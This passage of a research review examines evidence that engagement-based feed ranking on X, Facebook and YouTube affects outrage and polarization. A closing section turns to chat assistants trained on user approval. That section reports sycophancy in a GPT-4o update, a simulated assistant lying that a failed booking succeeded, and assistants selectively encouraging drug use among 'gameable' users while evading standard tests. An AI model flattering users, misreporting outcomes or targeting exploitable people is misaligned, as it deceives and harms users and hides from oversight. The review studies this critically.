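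The finding on enjoyment may also not carry over to larger platforms. Bluesky's users lean left. X and Meta have also refined their engagement feeds for years with far more data, so those feeds are probably more enjoyable, and harder for an alternative to match, than one built by a university team.

### Switching the algorithm off, and switching it on

The best-known experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. In one, published in 2023, Guess and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* lists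 three related experiments that also had null results: one removed reshared posts, one demoted like-minded sources and one removed political advertisements.

Bagchi and colleagues criticized the feed study for overlooking Facebook's emergency measures during that election, which may have made the ranked feed unusually mild. Gauthier and colleagues raise the possibility that a ranked feed changes people early on and the change lasts, in which case switching the feed off later would have little effect, even if its initial effect was large.

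The researchers tested this on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. About 76% of the 4,965 participants had been using the ranked feed, and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly told people in both groups which feed to use for the next seven weeks. They could then measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, comparing people who switched with those in the same group who kept their original feed.

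| Change in the share of people who … | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

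All the changes from switching on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching off are. The switching-off experiment was about three times as large as the switching-on experiment, so a lack of participants can't explain the absence of significant changes. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching on moved opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimated effect of switching off was close to zero, whereas a simple reversal would have moved opinion by the same amount in the other direction.

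Changes in which accounts people followed may explain this. X's ranked feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological one (27% versus 22%) and fewer from news organizations (11% versus 27%). People who switched the ranked feed on began following conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. After seven weeks with the ranked feed, even a person's chronological feed contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have otherwise.

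Some rough arithmetic shows how this makes the two experiments' results differ. Suppose conservative posts make up 15% of someone's chronological feed, and ranking always adds 3 points to the chronological share. Switching the algorithm on immediately raises the share to 18%. As the person follows more conservative accounts, the chronological share rises to 24% and the ranked share to 27%. The share has then risen 12 points since the algorithm was switched on, but switching it off lowers the share by only 3 points, to 24%.

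Lum and Lazovich described this slower feedback loop, which runs through the accounts users follow, and there is now evidence for it from a randomized experiment. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimate comes from the minority of participants who ran a browser extension. The true increase in the chronological feed could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points.

People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently to the algorithmic one. They were older and better educated, and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they can't rule out unmeasured ones, such as a stronger wish to control the feed. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so many of these people had probably already tried and rejected it.

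The shift was toward one party's positions rather than extremes. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of it, and Democrats' views barely moved. Switching the ranked feed on or off didn't change affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. The experiment can't show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the weight the ranking gives to engagement could be responsible, but so could a deliberate choice by X.

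### Moving only the hostile posts

An intervention that directly targets hostile posts can change people's feelings about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking but moved hostile political posts within it. Their browser extension sent each batch of posts to a language model, which checked the political ones for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the experiment, about one in nine posts in participants' feeds met this test.

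The 1,256 people who completed the study used X for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were unchanged for the first three days. The researchers then moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds. For others, they added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

| | Hostile posts demoted | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
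| Warmth toward the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 degrees | −2.6 degrees |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

This is good causal evidence that hostile posts affect feelings about political opponents. The effect appeared in both directions. About three-quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended. Changes in anger and sadness had already disappeared by then, and warmth may have returned to its old level soon afterwards.

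Piccardi and colleagues removed much more hostility than a chronological feed would. If ranking had raised hostile posts from 8% of a feed to 10.6%, switching to a chronological feed would remove about a quarter of them, because the accounts a person follows would still supply the rest. If the effect on warmth were proportional, a cut of that size would change warmth by about 0.6 degrees, well below the 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues designed their study to detect. This could help explain why replacing the whole feed, on Meta's platforms or on X, didn't measurably change polarization.

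The effect may not be proportional to the number of hostile posts. Adding 23% more of them changed warmth by about as much as removing 91%. The added posts all suited the reader's politics, so they may have had more influence than the average hostile post. But chance is an equally good explanation, since the plausible range for the second effect runs from 0.2 to 4.8 degrees.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or reacted to posts, and suggest that platforms could demote hostility without losing much engagement. The study was too small to support this, at least for reposts. The repost rate roughly doubled when hostile posts were added, from 0.52% to 1.07% of posts, and even that difference wasn't statistically significant.

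They also found that political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. On this evidence, engagement ranking might increase hostility mainly by promoting politics in general. Milli and colleagues' Twitter results suggest a further effect, since the difference in anger was larger among political tweets than among all tweets. The two findings can both be true if people reply to hostile posts and like moderate ones. A formula that gives extra weight to replies would then favour hostile posts even when total reactions are equal.

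### Six months on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tests whether effects like these last, and whether users leave when their feed becomes less divisive. From September 2024 to February 2025, its researchers used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of five treatment groups, and left a control group's feeds unchanged. The full sample was 9,386 people.

| Treatment | What it did | Effect on polarization |
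|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
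| Add News | Added posts from credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five treatments, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's warmth toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own side. The researchers found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

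The effect is small and could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen ten outcomes in advance. If none of the treatments had worked and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one result would look significant. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. But all five treatments had effects in the same direction, and the change in warmth is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found, so the effect seems more likely to be real than not. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people could still see their usual feeds on their phones, which would have diluted the effect.

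Most users didn't leave, which answers Lorenz-Spreen's worry about bridging. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Diverse Approval was the only treatment that reduced time spent on X. It was also the closest to bridging-based ranking, though it used a model's guess about what each party would approve of instead of actual votes.

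Users' experiences got slightly worse on average, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes treatments. Both added posts from accounts users didn't follow, and the researchers suggest these may have displaced posts users valued. The treatment that only reordered posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences.

### Which studies isolate the objective

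These studies changed different parts of the system, so they don't all test the explanation that blames the objective.

| Study | What differs between the feeds | Does it isolate the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues, ranked against chronological | The ranking rule and the pool of posts | No |
| Milli and colleagues, stated preferences | Only the rule for choosing from the same tweets, compared with a feed chosen by engagement | Largely, but nobody used the feed |
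| Epstein and colleagues | Selection from followed accounts only | It separates selection from following, but without an experiment |
| Northwestern University's Bluesky experiment | The whole ranking rule, which the researchers wrote | More nearly than any other experiment on live feeds |
| Guess and colleagues; Gauthier and colleagues | The whole feed | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The amount of hostile content | No, it isolates exposure |
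| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | The order of posts in two treatments, and the posts themselves in three | Partly |

The studies that come closest to isolating the effect of the ranking objective, on Bluesky and in the stated-preference simulation, both found that engagement ranking selects angrier or more hostile posts than another rule would. These results support the claim that engagement ranking promotes outrage. But because neither study changed one weight at a time, they don't show how much of the outrage comes from replies, reposts or time spent reading.

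The weaker results on attitudes are consistent with this. A feed can change completely in a day, but people's feelings about a political party build up over years and also depend on family, news and events. Opinions on current issues seem easier to move than party loyalties, as Gauthier and colleagues found. Timing also matters. Milli and colleagues found an effect when they asked for reactions right after each tweet, while Guess and colleagues asked weeks or months later and found none.

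None of these experiments could detect how creators would adapt to a new ranking, as Clementson's argument about the supply of posts implies. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* predicts that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more, both because creators would adapt and because people who had become less hostile would share less hostile posts.

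## What happened when companies changed their own ranking goals

When a company changes its ranking for everyone, creators have to adapt, which they did not have to do in the field experiments. These changes are therefore useful for studying how ranking affects what people post. But they rarely have a control group, companies change several things at once, and most of the evidence comes from the companies or from leaked documents.

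A company can change its ranking system in three ways. It can alter the objective by reweighting reactions, add a filter that demotes or removes a category of posts, or change whose posts reach whom. Facebook's best-known change altered both the objective and whose posts reached whom.

### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interactions

During 2017, people commented, liked and reshared less on Facebook, and the company's teams never fully worked out why. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its News Feed by "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said this would bring friends and family closer and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 show that the company also wanted to stop the decline in engagement.

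Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes Facebook's original weights. A like was worth 1 point; an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, 5; a reply to an event invitation, 15; and a "significant" comment, message or reshare, 30. Facebook multiplied the total by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was still worth 9 points. A comment needed only about five different words to count as significant, whether it was an insult or a condolence.

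Facebook chose these weights in little more than a month. It asked over 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful, and they cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on reshares of their posts, yet a reshare counted at least five times as much as a like. The company also estimated how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments, so the weights partly reflected what would keep people posting rather than what they found meaningful.

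Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that in tests from August 2018 the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. Metz cites an internal note that attributes increases in revenue and in time spent looking at the News Feed during 2018 to MSI, so the evidence on time spent is inconsistent. In repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

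### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care and animals struggled. One BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the posts attracted more negative comments. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative headline can produce both.

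Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but added that "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

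This is direct evidence that people who post respond to the ranking weights, as formal models of creators assume, but it doesn't measure how much they respond. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their negative campaigning. Insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics and social issues rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence, so the rise can't be attributed to the ranking change alone.

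Facebook's own researchers found that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users, which suggests that the shift toward those connections helped. They blamed the other part of the change, the heavy weight on reshares, for amplifying angry voices, and noted that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

They also proposed a more specific correction, which was to reduce "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for posts about civic matters and health limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but, according to a colleague's memo, would not launch it if there was a "material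 tradeoff" with MSI. In August 2021 Facebook began expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook disputes the wider story. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had grown for decades before Facebook existed. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper's series of "deliberate mischaracterizations". A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because Facebook had already ranked posts by likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested three versions before the launch. Stone's point about society is fair, but it doesn't contradict the reports that parties changed what they posted.

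### The falling value of an angry reaction

The emoji reactions provide a cleaner case, because Facebook repeatedly changed their weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the values, measured in likes:

| | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* correctly objects to the headline on that article because the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions. Facebook set out to reward any reaction that took more effort than a like, not anger in particular. Zuckerberg encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although doing so led the system to show them more of it.

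Angry reactions were rare. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, against one point for a like, angry reactions would have added only about 3% as many points as likes. The weight mattered for the few posts that drew many angry reactions. Suppose one post is expected to get 100 likes and 100 angry reactions, and another 300 likes. At a weight of 5, the first post leads by 600 points to 300. At 1.5 it trails by 250 to 300, and at 0 by 100 to 300.

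In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving those reactions less weight that year, but managers refused to treat some emotions differently from others. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it.

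After Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook did not change. This is some of the best evidence that the objective matters, because the company changed only how much a reaction counted and did not have to identify bad posts. Merrill and Oremus do not give the sizes of these effects. Facebook also planned to stop counting deleted and single-character comments at around the same time, and some of the improvement may have come from that change, since a single-character comment had been worth 15 likes.

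### What YouTube and X chose to reward

In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time over views, since a misleading title can win a click but not hold a viewer. A video with a 4% chance of a click that holds viewers for eight minutes has an expected watch time of 0.32 minutes, compared with 0.10 for a video with a 10% chance that holds them for one minute, so it ranks higher despite getting fewer clicks. YouTube wrote in January 2019 that it had updated its system "to focus on viewer satisfaction instead of views", using likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent", and was recommending clickbait less often. None of this shows how the changes affected extreme videos. Ranking by watch time penalizes a disappointing video, but a two-hour conspiracy broadcast that satisfies its audience does very well.

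X may be moving in the same direction. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026).

X has disclosed more about its objective than the other companies. In 2023, as Twitter, it became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. But Social Media Today reports that the company never updated that code, and when X published a new system in January 2026, Musk said an AI model had been doing the ranking since November. On August 13, 2026, X added the weights actually in use, and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them. The 2023 column below comes from PostEverywhere, and the last column comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*,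 an outside reader's account of the release in early December.

| Predicted reaction | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between people who follow each other |
| Copying the link to share it | Not rewarded | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (any negative feedback except a report) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

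The largest reward in 2023 was 75 points, for a reply that the post's author then responded to. This favours conversation, including quarrels. By August 2026, the weight of an ordinary reply had fallen from 27 times that of a like to 10 times.

This is not enough to change the order of the calm and hostile posts in the first section's example. With the 2023 weights for likes and replies, the hostile post scores 0.57 and the calm one 0.19. With the August 2026 weights, they score 0.23 and 0.10. The negative weights matter more. In 2023, a 0.52% chance of negative feedback on the hostile post would have put the calm one first. In August 2026, a 0.30% chance of a "not interested" click was enough.

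People easily misread such weights. After the August release, some users calculated that one report cancels 468 likes. X explained the next day that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. For an average post, the report penalty therefore offsets less than half of the score from predicted likes. A large weight may do no more than give a rare reaction some influence on the ranking.

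X has also started to consider why people react. Mick describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and according to X's own text, predicted replies don't count if a post is labelled as reply bait. One switch is missing from the public code, so this rule may not be active yet. If it is, it would deal with posts with lines like "reply if you agree" more easily than posts that draw replies by insulting many of their readers. X has a separate label for insults aimed at people, which keeps a post out of strangers' feeds. The code contains a further 70% cut, named "negativity" but switched off, for strangers' posts with an unusually high ratio of reposts to likes or far more link clicks than usual.

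These releases describe the rules but not their effects. The field experiments on X ended before 2026, so they can't show whether the new weights reduced hostility. As well as changing the weights, X replaced the model that makes the predictions, and in July 2026 it fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with accounts people didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* says the January release left unclear what part the Grok model plays in deciding which posts come first.

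### Penalizing what is almost banned

Instead of changing its ranking objective, a company can demote a category of content. Zuckerberg argued for this in a November 2018 note, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials. He wrote that wherever the company draws the line for what it allows, people on average engage more with content as it gets close to that line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He said the pattern held for almost every category, including suggestive photos and offensive posts that fall short of hate speech.

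If that is true, banning more content won't remove the incentive. The most provocative posts still allowed will get the most engagement, so creators will make posts that come close to the new limit. Zuckerberg therefore proposed reducing a post's distribution more the closer it gets to the limit, so that creators no longer benefit from being provocative.

The note gives no figures for the claim, and it leaves open whether people are drawn to content because it is nearly forbidden or because it is sensational, since some sensational content is always close to the line. The pattern also does not seem to hold everywhere. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts on X drew no more reactions than moderate ones. Still, it is striking that the head of a company funded by engagement described the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want so plainly, in the same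 year that Facebook gave comments more weight in its ranking.

The penalty also has to outweigh the extra engagement a post gets. If a borderline post gets three times the engagement of a calm one, halving its score leaves it 50% ahead, and only a cut of more than two-thirds puts it behind. At Facebook, an average post scored a few hundred points, and a standard demotion halved that. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Such a post would need about 22 halvings to become average. One employee wrote of the "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

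Facebook's ranking objective and its penalties could conflict. In April 2019 the company introduced a way to demote posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, but each angry reaction still earned a post four points.

YouTube had better results. In January 2019 it began to reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In June, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that views of such content from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States. In December, its *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported an average 70% drop in watch time from recommendations to people who didn't subscribe to the channel, comparing four weeks in September and October with January.

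A change in taste can't easily explain such a large fall in nine months, though views of the most extreme right-wing channels had been declining since 2017. The fall suggests that a strong enough filter can sharply cut exposure while the rest of the ranking still favours engagement. Kalimeris and colleagues' experiment with demoting borderline nudity on Facebook suggests the same.

However, YouTube's figure excludes viewing that came from subscriptions, searches and links from other sites, which is how most viewers of extremist channels arrived in Chen and colleagues' records from 2020. If those routes supplied 70 of every 100 hours of borderline viewing in January, and nothing else changed, a 70% cut in the remaining 30 hours would reduce the total by only 21%. YouTube has also not published the list of videos it counted. If it used the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the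 result, any borderline videos the classifier missed would be neither demoted nor counted.

YouTube made over 30 changes in 2019, so outsiders can't tell which ones worked. It promoted established news sources next to borderline videos, and in June it tightened its rules on hate speech, which removed some videos. Audits made after 2019 mostly found few recommendations of extreme channels. This fits YouTube's account, but the audits can't confirm the size of the drop it reported without a comparable audit from before the changes.

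A filter needs a definition of what to target, a classifier that recognizes it in every language, and a company willing to keep applying both. Creators can also learn what triggers the penalty and stay just short of it, where the ranking objective still rewards reactions. Changing a ranking weight avoids most of these difficulties. Facebook's staff argued in 2019 that changing the weights of emoji reactions would raise fewer policy concerns than trying to identify toxic comments. But changing a weight is less precise, because it demotes justified anger along with the rest.

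Companies can also easily withdraw filters. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and drop some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Posts that those restrictions had kept out could then compete with other posts for reactions.

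## Assistants trained on user approval: what has been observed

A company training a chat assistant must also choose what to reward, and user approval is as convenient a measure as clicks are for a feed. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the new version within days because the model was too agreeable. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on approval.

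### How ratings become behaviour

Language models usually start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a large amount of text. They then learn to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Finally, developers adjust them with a training signal, which is feedback such as ratings, comparisons or usage data.

To use comparisons, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer. They then train a reward model, a second model that predicts these choices by giving each answer a score r. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard formulas (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback):

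chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant. The parameter β determines how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief, the assistant initially agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores about 0.41 higher. Training raises the rate of agreement to 27% if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10.

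Developers can also generate several answers to each message and show the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant itself. This method, called best-of-N, works much like a feed that ranks a few candidates.

### The four explanations applied to assistants

| Explanation | In a feed | In an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Weights on likes, replies or watch time | Weights on ratings, comparisons, conversation length or return visits |
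| Feedback loop | Clicks update the user's profile and retrain the ranking model | Developers retrain the assistant on its own users' reactions, and stored memories of earlier chats affect later answers |
| Community voting | Votes rank a post for every visitor | Votes between pairs of answers train one reward model for all users |
| User supply and demand | People post extreme material, and some people look for it | Training text contains extreme or flattering material, and users bring their own beliefs and wishes for affirmation |

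The feedback loop can work through memory, which can change the next answer to one person, or more slowly through retraining, which changes the assistant for everyone at the next update.

The analogy with feeds is imperfect because an assistant writes its content instead of selecting from existing posts. It can produce a fluent defence of a belief that only one user holds, so a small supply of extreme material offers less protection than it does on a feed.

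Drift can also occur without the assistant's average answer becoming more extreme, because an assistant trained on approval may agree with moderates and extremists alike. In De Pasquale and colleagues' opinion model, someone at 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 1 would stay there if every answer matched their opinion, whereas ten balanced items would bring them to about 0.66 if α is 0.1. The harm in that model is that agreement leaves extreme opinions uncorrected. Agreement may also push people further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found sycophantic chatbots made users' attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence.

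Assistants have no baseline equivalent to the chronological feed. Researchers usually compare a model with an earlier version of itself or with a correct answer, and some of the dispute about causes is about which earlier version to use.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the assistant's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

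The longer account describes training with several separately weighted reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings have half the weight of the main signal, the frank answer wins by 1.05 to 0.95. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer wins by 1.4 to 1.3.

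OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The small trial with users measured thumbs-up ratings, choices between answers and usage, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy, and it released the model because users liked it. User approval therefore influenced this update through both the training objective and the tests, as engagement can influence a feed.

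This is the most direct evidence from a widely used assistant that the objective matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update changed how the model used memory and added newer data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't describe a trial that removed only the ratings signal. It has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly. Its account covers flattery and bad advice, and includes no measurements of political extremity.

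### Rewarding longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments in deliberately training for engagement at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The team trained reward models on records of how users had reacted to past messages. The chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and the app displayed the one with the highest reward-model score.

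One month-long trial compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive and reflective selves allows for this mismatch. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference in retention between the first two reward models could be smaller than it looks. In other tests, reward models increased conversation length by up to 70%.

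These results show that a simple engagement signal can change what a chatbot tells people and how long they stay. Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement, not whether the replies became more flattering, false or extreme. They also planned to create a complete feedback loop, which they called a "data fly-wheel", by repeatedly retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on new conversations, but the published trials used fixed models.

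### Learning which users to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated such a loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to see what it might teach a model. Language models played the users and rated an assistant's answers. The researchers trained the assistant on the highest- and lowest-rated answers, then repeated the process with the updated version. The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training.

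The researchers chose settings in which approval and good advice could conflict. When simulated users wanted support for their political opinions, the assistant learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinions were. It had often agreed before training, so training strengthened an existing habit. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it.

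In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and rated the assistant higher if they tried it and enjoyed it. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. Long-horizon recommenders can have the same incentive to change people. Williams and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their setting was unrealistic.

The most troubling result came from conversations resembling therapy, in which the researchers made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward the assistant for encouraging behaviour such as drug use. The assistant learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A single model can thus personalize its responses without a separate profile for each user. Paid annotators are harder to exploit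 this way because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained none of the cues that triggered the bad advice. Averages in viewing records can miss changes in a similar way.

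Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging people from travelling.

These results depend on how the simulated users gave their ratings. Williams and colleagues designed the gameable users to reward harmful encouragement, so the study shows the effect of training on such feedback but doesn't measure how often real people give it. They reported the 2% result for therapy conversations and didn't test whether an assistant would learn to express political agreement only with a few extreme users.

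Real users seem to differ in whether they want affirmation from a chatbot. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. Some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation actively sought affirmation. Others found the flattery irritating and tested for it, for example by proposing a deliberately bad business idea to see whether the chatbot would object. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit aren't typical users, so these accounts can't show how common each attitude is. They do suggest that some users want affirmation, and that training on average approval will give some users responses they don't want.

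### Writing for an audience

Language models can also act as creators by writing the posts that feeds rank. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated people chose between them. They then trained the model on the majority's choice, so the method resembles community voting. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

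The abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which sounds enormous. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with text feedback, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Problem | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
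| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, mostly by a few points or less. The tenth fell, even though the Llama model's posts became slightly more popular. Populist rhetoric is the closest of these measures to partisan hostility. In one example, the original message called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, and the trained model's version attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

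It isn't clear how much of the change came from competing for approval. The Qwen model's sales pitches hardly became more persuasive, winning 50.5% of comparisons with the original model's, yet misrepresentation increased. Training a model on its own writing may have caused some of that increase, and the comparison with untrained models can't separate the two effects. El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches 56% of the time. This confirms that the pitches were more appealing, but it doesn't show that dishonesty was the reason.

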